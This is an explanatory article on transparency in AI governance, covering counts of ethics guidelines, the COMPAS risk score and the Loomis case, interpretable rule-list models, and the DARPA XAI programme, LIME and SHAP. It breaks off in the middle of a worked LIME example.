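# Transparency in AI governance: what explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability let people understand

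## Why transparency became the most often named principle in AI ethics

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means making information about an AI system available to the people who are affected by it, work with it or supervise it. This information can range from a notice that the system is in use to details of its data, code, test results and reasons for a single decision. Governments, companies, universities and campaign groups have published at least two hundred AI ethics guidelines, most of them between 2017 and 2019. In the largest reviews of these documents, transparency appears more often than fairness, safety or privacy.

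The usual argument for transparency is that people cannot contest, correct or sensibly rely on a system they do not understand. Researchers in two fields try to supply that understanding. Explainable AI (XAI) methods, most of them from 2016 or later, give people reasons for a model's individual outputs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran an XAI programme from 2017 to 2021. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to work out what computation it performs.

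### The black-box problem

Suppose a bank decides on loans with three written rules. It refuses anyone who has missed a payment in the past year, refuses anyone whose debts exceed their yearly income, and approves everyone else. A clerk can apply these rules by hand, and a refused applicant can see which rule led to the refusal. Researchers call a model this simple interpretable, because a person can follow it from input to output.

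A neural network does the same job by arithmetic rather than by rules that someone wrote. Developers choose a layout and a learning procedure and supply records of past loans. The procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, until the outputs fit the records. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero.

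A single unit in a neural network might compute max(0, income − debt), in tens of thousands of euros, with a higher value making approval more likely. An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 gets a value of 2, and another 10,000 euros of income raises it to 3. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 3 gets 0, and the same increase changes nothing because 2 − 3 is still negative. More income therefore helps the first applicant but not the second. The reason is easy to see with one unit, but a large network has millions or billions of weights, in layers that feed into one another, and the effect of any input can depend on all the other inputs.

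AI systems can be hard to understand even when nothing about them is secret. As Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers can typically read every weight, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation. Engineers call a device a black box when they look only at its inputs and outputs. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a system can be open to inspection and still so complex that it might as well be a black box.

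*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" when a bank could find out why its system refused a loan but does not tell the applicant. It is "standard" when the bank's own analysts do not know either, which is common with neural networks. It is "deep" when no analyst could possibly know what the system might do. A law that forces disclosure can remove shallow opacity, but it does little about standard opacity unless somebody also does research into how the system works.

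Explainability usually means that someone can give a person reasons for an output, and interpretability usually means that a person can follow how the model itself works, but people use both terms loosely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, treat the terms as synonyms and describe mechanistic interpretability as a branch of explainable AI that serves researchers rather than the public. *Explanatory pragmatism*, a paper on medical AI, finds no overarching definition of explainability and warns that researchers risk talking past one another.

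### What the reviewers counted

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made one of the first large counts of the principles named in AI ethics documents. They found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, labelled the relevant passages with short codes, and grouped the codes under eleven principles. Transparency appeared most often, in 73 of the 84 documents (87%). Justice and fairness appeared in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

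Two of the three researchers, Ienca and Vayena, then repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020). They searched four existing lists and the websites of 45 leading AI companies, and had 116 documents after excluding legislation and anything from intergovernmental bodies. Transparency appeared in 101 of them, again 87%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the four lists was their own from 2019 and they kept the same codes.

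*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), the largest review, covers 200 documents from 37 countries, gathered from two public collections and a web search. Ten researchers divided the documents and coded them by hand, and one person then reviewed all 200 for consistency. Transparency was the most common of 17 principles and appeared in 82.5% of the documents, followed by reliability and safety at 78%.

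Reviews of fewer documents rank the principles differently. In Thilo Hagendorff's review of 21 prominent documents, as summarised by Corrêa and colleagues, accountability, privacy and justice each appeared in 77% and transparency in only 68%. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found fairness in all 36 documents they reviewed and transparency in 94%. Transparency's first place therefore depends in part on which documents a reviewer includes and how broadly the reviewer defines the category. The two Zurich reviews counted eight terms as transparency, among them "communication", "disclosure" and "showing". In the automated part of the 2020 review, a single match anywhere in a document was enough. Corrêa and colleagues also counted explainability and auditability as transparency. A narrower category would have scored lower, but no reviewer reports by how much.

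A count of mentions also doesn't measure how much emphasis each publisher puts on transparency. A publisher who spends ten pages on it counts the same as one who lists it among a dozen values. The count doesn't measure action either. In the largest review, 98% of the documents contained guidelines without legal force, and only 2% contained practical means of carrying out the principles.

Organizations that publish AI ethics guidelines use "transparency" to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues found demands to disclose the use of AI, source code, the use of data, the evidence behind a system, its limitations, the person responsible for it, investments in it and its possible effects. Ienca and Vayena sorted the demands into two groups. One concerns algorithms and data processing, and its usual remedy is explainable AI. The other concerns the conduct of people and institutions: telling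 people what happens to their data, not deploying systems in secret, and keeping conflicts of interest out of oversight. Private companies tended to reduce transparency to technical methods of explanation, while data protection authorities stressed audits. Governments and campaign groups called for openness about human conduct more often than companies did.

Small differences in wording can matter as much. Corrêa and colleagues compare two similar-looking definitions. One includes audits and an individual's "right to know". Under the other, people should be able to look "under the hood", with explanations suited to regulators, data scientists and consumers, but it mentions neither an audit nor a right. A company could satisfy the second with good documentation, without ever letting an outsider test its system. The Finnish software company Tieto instead promised systems that can explain themselves,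 so part of the explanation has to come from the system.

The reviews show broad agreement that people should know more about AI systems, but not on who should know what.

### Why the word spread

In the documents that Corrêa and colleagues date to 2014, transparency ranked outside the top ten principles, behind fairness, reliability and dignity. Accountability ranked first in 2017, and transparency replaced it in 2018, when publishers issued 61 of the 200 documents. The early rankings rest on very few texts, since only about 6% of the documents in the Council of Europe review predate 2016. The 2018 ranking draws on more documents, and researchers have proposed several causes for the change.

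The most obvious explanation is technical, and it must be part of the answer, but it fits the dates poorly. After a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, companies and public bodies put learned models into sensitive uses. Unlike written rules, which people could at least read, these models worked in ways that nobody had a good theory for. Without opaque systems, there would be little to make transparent. But transparency became prominent in the guidelines only six years after the contest.

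Public scandals fit the dates of the guidelines better. Corrêa and colleagues point to the 2016 report of racial disparities in COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. They also cite two events from 2018, the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car and the discovery that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data for political advertising without consent. These scandals may well explain why so many organisations published guidelines at once, but they explain less well why transparency was named most often. The complaints were about discrimination, safety and consent, so one would expect fairness, safety and privacy to lead.

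The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably also gave the demand for transparency a legal vocabulary and a deadline in Europe, but it cannot explain the demand elsewhere. It took effect in May 2018, with a disputed right to an explanation of automated decisions. The timing is close, and Ienca and Vayena found more emphasis on transparency in documents from the Council of Europe's member states than in those from its observer states, which include the United States, Canada and Japan. But documents from the rest of the world referred to transparency more often than European ones did, and the five leading principles were the same in North America as in Europe.

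A more philosophical explanation is that every other principle depends on transparency. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that most fitted the four classic principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They called what remained "explicability", which combines intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). To make sure that a system does good and avoids harm, they argue, people must understand what good or harm it is doing. To decide freely whether to let a machine make a decision for them, people must know how it would act in their place. And to hold somebody accountable for an unjust result, they must understand something of why it happened.

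The guidelines support this. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found that publishers recommended transparency as a means to both justice and autonomy. People with different aims will all name a principle that serves those aims. The November 2018 paper is weaker evidence of cause, since much of that year's wave of guidelines was already in print. It is better read as an explanation of why so many lists had independently included the same principle. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 paper on medicine, accepts that "explicability" works as an umbrella term for many concepts. People can therefore agree on the term while wanting different things from it.

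One explanation is that organisations risk little by endorsing transparency, especially in documents that aren't legally binding. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that it rose because interpretability was already an established research area with some techniques to offer. An organisation can more comfortably declare concern about a problem it has some idea how to solve than about labour rights or truthfulness. Corporate convenience doesn't seem to be the main reason, though, because companies in the same 200 documents named reliability most often (87.5%). Campaign groups most often named fairness (88.2%), and governments transparency (89.5%). Most of the government documents also had no legal force, so the low risk may have influenced governments too.

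The scandals and the European regulation seem to explain when transparency became prominent, and its usefulness to every other aim seems to explain why it was named so often. This is a judgement about plausibility, because nobody has tested the causes against one another, and five things that happened within a few years of each other are hard to separate.

### Whether transparency still leads

None of these reviews covers documents from 2025 or 2026, so their finding that transparency ranked first applies to the years around 2018. Even then, safety was close behind. Loss of human control over AI is harder to find in the counts. Fjeld and colleagues found calls for human control of technology in 69% of their documents. In the largest review, only about 2% of documents dealt solely with long-term risks such as misaligned superintelligence. Another 52% combined long-term and present concerns,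 but these ranged from existential risk to job losses and the environment.

The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026, after more than a year of inquiry. The first risk it lists is opacity. The committee says it is unclear why AI systems produce the results they do, and that people often do not know that anyone is using AI in a way that affects them. It asks for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. In the same summary, it credits the government with steps to reduce some risks, "especially around national security". Because the committee's remit is human rights, its order of concerns does not represent wider opinion, even in Britain. The report does suggest that opacity is still a leading concern where individual rights are the subject, while security has drawn more of the British government's action. A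 new count of guidelines might put either one first.

### Seeing a system and knowing it

A strong criticism of the transparency ideal came before most of the guidelines. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) question the idea, which they trace to the Enlightenment, that observation gives insight and insight gives the power to govern. They list ten ways this reasoning fails.

Transparency sometimes fails for political reasons. Exposure changes nothing if the exposed party is powerful enough to ignore it; one cited example is the trade in personal data. An organisation required to disclose its records can release all of them on paper, hiding the important one among hundreds of reams. Transparency also leaves oversight to individuals, who may lack the time or training for it.

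Full access to a system also does not guarantee that people will understand it. When Google's photo application labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the fault lay. A system that keeps learning will have changed by the time anybody has finished inspecting it, so code and data disclosed today describe only today's version. Ananny and Crawford conclude that people should look across the whole system, including the institutions, staff and data around the code, and ask what good each disclosure does.

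In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel responds to a different group of sceptics, who had advised scientists to stop seeking transparency in simulations too complex to follow. Creel argues that transparency comes in three kinds, and that a person can have one without the others. This also answers part of Ananny and Crawford's case.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers have added so many local fixes over the years that the program no longer quite follows the written procedure. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on a particular machine with particular data. For example, when cosmic rays flip bits in the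 electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, the algorithm and code are both correct, so someone has to examine that run to find the error.

It follows that being unable to make a system fully transparent is a poor reason to stop trying. A scientist looking for a corrupted measurement, for example, needs only run transparency. This is a good reply to the argument from complexity, but it does not answer the political objections, because Creel expressly sets aside governments and companies that conceal information, and users who cannot understand what they receive. Floridi and colleagues offer a better reply to those objections. They proposed intelligibility only alongside audits, court procedures for examining algorithmic decisions, and a way for injured people to get redress. Ananny and Crawford's criticism applies to any policy that stops at disclosure, but much less to one that gives a particular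 person a particular piece of knowledge and the means to act on it.

### Understanding as the ability to answer "what if"

Philosophers have examined what it means to understand a system more carefully than the people who write guidelines. Zednik starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system. Zednik takes the elements that matter to be those a person can cite to explain what the system does, and these vary from person to person. A software engineer may need to know the weights or the patterns that a network has learned to represent. A bank teller has to know what sort of data goes in each field and which output to pass on, and can do the job well without knowing anything about the weights.

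In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) complains that researchers build explanations without first asking what understanding is, which leaves their methods without a well-defined goal. A later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, proposes testing how well people understand a system by how successfully they use it. The chapter builds on work by Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom understanding is the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different.

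The unit that computed max(0, income − debt) shows how the test works. If somebody tells both applicants that income counts in their favour, the applicant with the small debt can correctly predict what a rise in salary would do, but the applicant with the large debt will predict wrongly, even if the explanation felt clear. By this standard, the explanation gave the first applicant some understanding but left the second with a false belief. A survey asking whether they found the explanation helpful could miss this difference.

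Philosophers of science have mostly held that an explanation must be true. Many XAI methods fail this condition by design, because they replace a complicated model with a simpler one that only approximates it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. Páez accepts this and gives up the demand for strict truth, requiring only that a simplified model be true enough for its purpose.

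Calling an explanation "true enough" can excuse a lot of inaccuracy. The "what if" test partly addresses this problem by making the claim checkable. The simplified rule "if your debt exceeds your income, a little more income will not help" is right for an applicant who owes three times what they earn, but false for anyone whose debt only slightly exceeds their income. Whether the simplification is good enough depends on the questions people use it to answer. Researchers can test the real model on those questions and compare the results with those the simplified rule implies. This measures faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

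Mechanistic interpretability extends the questions from a network's inputs to its internal workings. Williams and colleagues describe a mechanistic explanation as an account of the parts and activities that produce a behaviour. Such an explanation is particularly useful for intervention, because someone who knows the parts can predict the effect of changing or removing one. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. A biologist may study cells or whole organs, depending on the problem, and they think researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it helps predict and control what the network does.

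### Four uses of understanding

People want to understand AI systems for different reasons, and which "what if" questions matter depends on the reason. Four reasons are common: people affected by a decision want to contest it, users want to decide when to rely on a system, developers want to repair it, and overseers want to verify that it is lawful or safe.

The refused loan applicant wants to know whether the bank had the facts right and what would have changed the result. Müller observes that a person who asks "why?" after a refusal is asking for a justification, so an explanation of causes alone will not satisfy the applicant. Even a perfect account of how the home address affected the score would leave open whether the bank should have used the address at all, which may be what the applicant wants to dispute.

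A doctor using a diagnostic program must decide whether to follow each output. Creel reports that doctors leave such programs unused because they come without explanations, even where the programs have been shown to reduce errors, so too little reliance does harm as well as too much. When making this decision, it helps to know whether the program would still be right if the patient differed from those in its training data. An explanation doesn't help doctors decide when to rely on the program if it makes them trust it more in every case, including those where it is wrong.

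Developers need to know what would happen if they changed part of a system. In ordinary software, they can fix an error by correcting the faulty line of code, though finding it can take luck. Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. When a neural network makes an error, there may be no faulty line to correct. Developers must find the internal part responsible, or change the training and hope that this fixes the error, and then check that they have not broken something else.

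Regulators, auditors and other overseers need to know about many decisions, including those the system has not yet made. They must also be able to check the developer's claims, and an explanation supplied by the developer is not enough for that on its own. A bank's letter that gives low income as the reason for a refusal may be all an applicant needs to correct a wrong figure. But a regulator could read ten thousand such letters and still not know whether the bank's model would have treated the same applicants differently if they had been twenty years older.

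## The COMPAS sentencing score: secret software and simple alternatives

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. By 2018 American authorities had used it on more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In 2016 a defendant named Eric Loomis asked Wisconsin's highest court for a new sentencing hearing because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores, though neither the judge nor Loomis could see how the program calculated them.

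### What Loomis could see

Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, had designed it to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. The program used Loomis's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, all of them high, for his risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending at all and of reoffending violently.

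The report included a warning from the state's Department of Corrections that risk scores are not meant to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores as a factor in the sentence anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the crime, his record and the risk assessment. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

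Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighed the facts about him. Northpointe does not disclose this because it considers the method a trade secret, a defence that companies have also used under EU law. Loomis argued that the secrecy violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, because he could not check whether the information used to sentence him was accurate. He also objected that COMPAS based his score on the behaviour of a group and took his gender into account.

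Loomis lost on every point in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices reasoned that he had seen the scores and a list of 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, so he could correct a wrong answer or point to other facts that made the scores look wrong. But he could only check the inputs, not learn how they affected the scores. If the true number of arrests had been eight, nobody in the courtroom could have said whether the correction would lower his scores.

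Loomis and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers believed that it compared men only with other men. The justices ruled that using gender made the scores more accurate, but they did not establish which account was right.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, within limits. A judge may not use them to decide whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and may not treat them as decisive on whether a person can safely live under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

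- The vendor has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
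- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

These warnings give judges reason to be careful but no guidance on how to use the score. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority defendants still does not know by how much, or whether this applies to the person in court. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it works and got few answers. They had also refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to let Northpointe file a brief.

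The case was a weak test of secrecy in one respect. The trial judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that the scores had received "little or no weight".

### A dispute fought from outside the software

Two months before the ruling, the American news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS. Its reporters used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores with public criminal records and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk". The table gives the main results for general reoffending, taken from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

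| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with no new arrest, share scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those with a new arrest, share scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored as higher risk, share with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's reporters concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were unbiased because they were correct at about the same rate for both groups, as the last row suggests.

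Both sets of figures can be correct because the two groups had new arrests at different rates, about 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in these data. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a score labels 60% of the reoffenders higher risk, and 60% of the people with that label reoffend. In the first group, 50 people get the label and 30 of them reoffend, so 20 of the 50 who never reoffend are wrongly labeled (40%). In the second, 20 people get the label and 12 of them reoffend, so 8 of the 80 who never reoffend are wrongly labeled (10%). The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet people who never reoffend are four times as likely to get it in the first group. Publishing the software would not have settled which measure a court should care about.

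ProPublica's data also contained an error that inflated the overall rate of reoffending. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also affects the table's last row, but it makes little difference to the two error rates on which ProPublica based its charge of bias.

Northpointe kept its calculation secret. It gave ProPublica only the basics of the formula, so the reporters fitted their own statistical model to the scores. After adjusting for age, gender, prior offences and later reoffending, they found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

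Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that this does not show that COMPAS depends on race. According to Northpointe's documentation, each extra year of age lowers the raw score by a fixed amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line. In the Florida data they lie on a curve that falls by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33 but by only 0.021 a year after 50. Since age and race are correlated in these data, a model that treats age too simply can attribute an effect of age to race. After subtracting their curve from the scores, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

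Their reconstruction is also a conjecture, because they didn't have the answers to the 22 questions on education, work and drug use, and only Northpointe could confirm the curve. Anyone with the formula could have checked whether it included race.

### Secrecy and complexity

A model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand, like most deep neural networks, or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws this distinction and concludes that COMPAS was secret but not too complicated. Experts had designed it from surveys and their own knowledge of crime, without machine learning. Its documented formula for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of five quantities: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and a measure of education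 and work. Northpointe withheld the weights and how questionnaire answers feed into these quantities. This is what Müller calls shallow opacity, which disclosure can remove.

Even if COMPAS is not hard to follow, it is long. It uses 137 pieces of information, including how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. For 130 independent entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Loomis had 21 answers to check for errors.

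### Simpler models with the same accuracy

The secrecy of COMPAS is harder to defend because public methods seem to predict just as well. Abrahamson's opinion cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Florida data, with their sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend and were told after each guess whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. GCN (2018) reported that a simple model using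 only age and number of previous convictions reached 67%. Farid told the magazine it was "kind of obvious" that young people with many convictions are high-risk.

The company that makes COMPAS replied that the study confirmed the program's validity, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. This fairly answers the claim that COMPAS predicts nothing, but it doesn't justify keeping the method secret, since predictions based on two facts from a public record are just as good.

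The finding about lay people depended on the set-up. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same result. People who received feedback were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The researchers then asked about violent reoffending, which is much rarer, and gave some participants no feedback, since judges seldom learn how their predictions turn out. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and participants without feedback only 60%. Only 11% of these defendants reoffended violently, so COMPAS was right no more often than a prediction that nobody would, but these participants did much worse.

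The finding about simple models held up better. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. It scored 68% on the original task and matched COMPAS on violent crime. But two facts may not always be enough. The regression ranked defendants by risk more accurately when ten facts about matters such as work and drug use were added to the basic five.

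An even simpler kind of model is a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a rule applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that finds such lists. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules,

where λ is a penalty for length. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule must remove at least half a percentage point of error to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS drops the beginning of a list as soon as it can prove that no continuation would beat the best list found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same candidate conditions has a lower value on those past cases. For the Florida data it produced this list:

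1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new offence within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new offence.
4. Otherwise, predict no new offence.

An invented defendant, a man of 22 with two prior offences, is too old for rule 1, but rule 2 applies, so the prediction is a new offence. If one of the offences was committed by someone else with the same name, he can show that correcting the record changes the prediction. He can also see that the prediction would change if he were 24. Loomis could not answer such "what if" questions about his own scores.

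The list's weaknesses are also easy to find. It predicts a new offence for a man of 20 with a clean record and none for a woman of 20 with three prior offences. A defence lawyer could object to that immediately, whereas in Wisconsin the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. The list would probably not have given Loomis a better prediction, since his twelve arrests suggest more than three prior offences, but he would have known the reason for it.

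In tests on cases that CORELS had not seen, its lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Angelino and colleagues do not recommend these particular lists for use in court, and warn that they do not account for the different harms of wrongly detaining and wrongly releasing someone. The lists are also no fairer than COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. None of the best lists used race even when the program could choose it, but their error rates differed between Black and white defendants about as much as those of COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues found the same for a model that used only age. An interpretable model can therefore be unfair even though people can see what it does and argue about it.

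### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin, who also worked on CORELS, concludes that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with added explanations. This conclusion depends on whether interpretable models can be as accurate. Rudin says they usually can when the data are structured, meaning records with meaningful entries such as age, debt or number of arrests.

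Interpretable models have matched black boxes outside criminal justice too. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults, then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well, and one won a prize. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The researchers improved their predictions more by reading their models, noticing mistakes in the data and correcting them. An interpretable model can therefore end up more accurate, because people can see what is wrong with it.

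Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Data are limited, so many models often fit them almost equally well. If this set of models is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple one. The argument is plausible but does not guarantee a simple model for any given task, and Rudin presents it partly as a suspicion.

If a simple model is as accurate as a black box, there is a strong case against using the black box with an added explanation. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. It may also give the right output for the wrong reason. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race, a separate model could imitate a risk score quite well with a rule such as "high risk because Black", and mislead a defendant or judge into thinking the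 score used race when it did not.

Judges also have to combine a score with what else they know about a defendant. The trial judge in Wisconsin said that the COMPAS scores had reinforced the other reasons for the sentence, among them Loomis's record. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores are based largely on criminal history. If so, the judge partly counted the same record twice. Rudin and colleagues suspect that COMPAS depends less on criminal history than one might expect, in which case the scores may have added new information. Without the weights, a judge cannot know whether the scores mostly repeat the record or add to it.

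The claim of equal accuracy is much weaker for images, where the inputs are thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, and offers a partly interpretable network. To identify a bird, the network compares parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical head or throat, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. A person can see which parts were compared, but the network calculates their similarity through layers that nobody can read like a list of rules. Rudin offers no equivalent for language, and nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or answer a medical question.

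Rudin's comparisons also date from 2018 or earlier. If a newer method clearly outperformed simple models on criminal or credit records, the argument for using simple models there would be weaker, but a court would still have to decide whether the extra accuracy justified the loss of understanding.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would make organisations report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. The stricter rule would probably have ruled out COMPAS, since many simple models match its performance. Companies have little reason to develop such models voluntarily, because they cannot easily charge for three short rules. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Where a complex model is more accurate, or a lender prefers to keep one,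 people have to rely on separate explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP.

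## Explaining a loan model with LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a single output of a model that may be too complex for anyone to follow. Both are post-hoc methods, meaning they work on a finished model from the outside. Software changes the inputs of one case, records how the output responds, and gives each input variable a share of the result. This list of shares is called an input attribution. A bank could use it to tell a refused applicant how many points they lost because of their income and debt, while keeping its complex loan model. Researchers published LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, while DARPA was launching its explainable AI programme with a similar hope.

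### What DARPA's programme promised and found

DARPA wanted users to know when to rely on an AI system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides for the launch event, described a user who could only ask "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" With an explainable system, the same user could say "I know when to trust you". The intended users were analysts searching large amounts of video and other data, and operators deciding which missions to hand to autonomous vehicles.

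In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three strategies the teams could choose from. They could alter neural networks to learn more explainable patterns, train models with a more readable structure, or experiment on a black-box model from outside and infer a simpler model that approximates it. LIME was the paper's example of the last strategy.

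The launch slides also included a chart that showed the most accurate methods as the least explainable. The chart was labelled "notional" and plotted no measurements. Rudin's comparisons on criminal and credit records suggest that for such data the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is often small or absent.

Gunning and Aha wrote that DARPA's teams would have to measure an explanation's effectiveness by how it helps people, which requires experiments. The teams were to compare users who received full, partial or no explanations, and users of an ordinary system that could not produce them. They were to measure users' satisfaction and whether users could predict what it would do, did their task better and trusted the system appropriately.

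About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, some 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through an online marketplace. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Gunning's successor, Turek, reports that users preferred systems with explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. In one study, radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the medical condition itself, so they had learned something about the system. The slides don't give effect sizes for these findings. DARPA had also dropped its plan to test every team on common problems, which makes the methods hard to rank. Later experiments with clinicians tested more directly whether explanations help people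 notice a faulty model.

### How LIME explains one decision

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around one case. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. It has four steps:

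1. Describe the case as a set of pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text, patches of an image or facts about a loan applicant.
2. Make many copies of the case with randomly chosen pieces removed, and record the model's output for each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The usual weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
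4. Fit a simple weighted sum to the outputs, using only a few pieces and making errors on close copies count most. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

Suppose a bank's Model A looks at two facts, whether an applicant has a good income and whether they have low debt. It gives 0 points to someone with neither, 10 for good income alone, 0 for low debt alone and 30 for both. An applicant with both wants to know where the 30 points came from. There are only four possible versions of this applicant, so LIME can use them all instead of sampling. If each change halves the weight, the applicant's real record counts 1, the two records with one change count ½ each, and the record with two changes counts ¼. The best-fitting sum is then

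score ≈ −8.9 + 23.3 × (good income) + 13.3 × (low debt),

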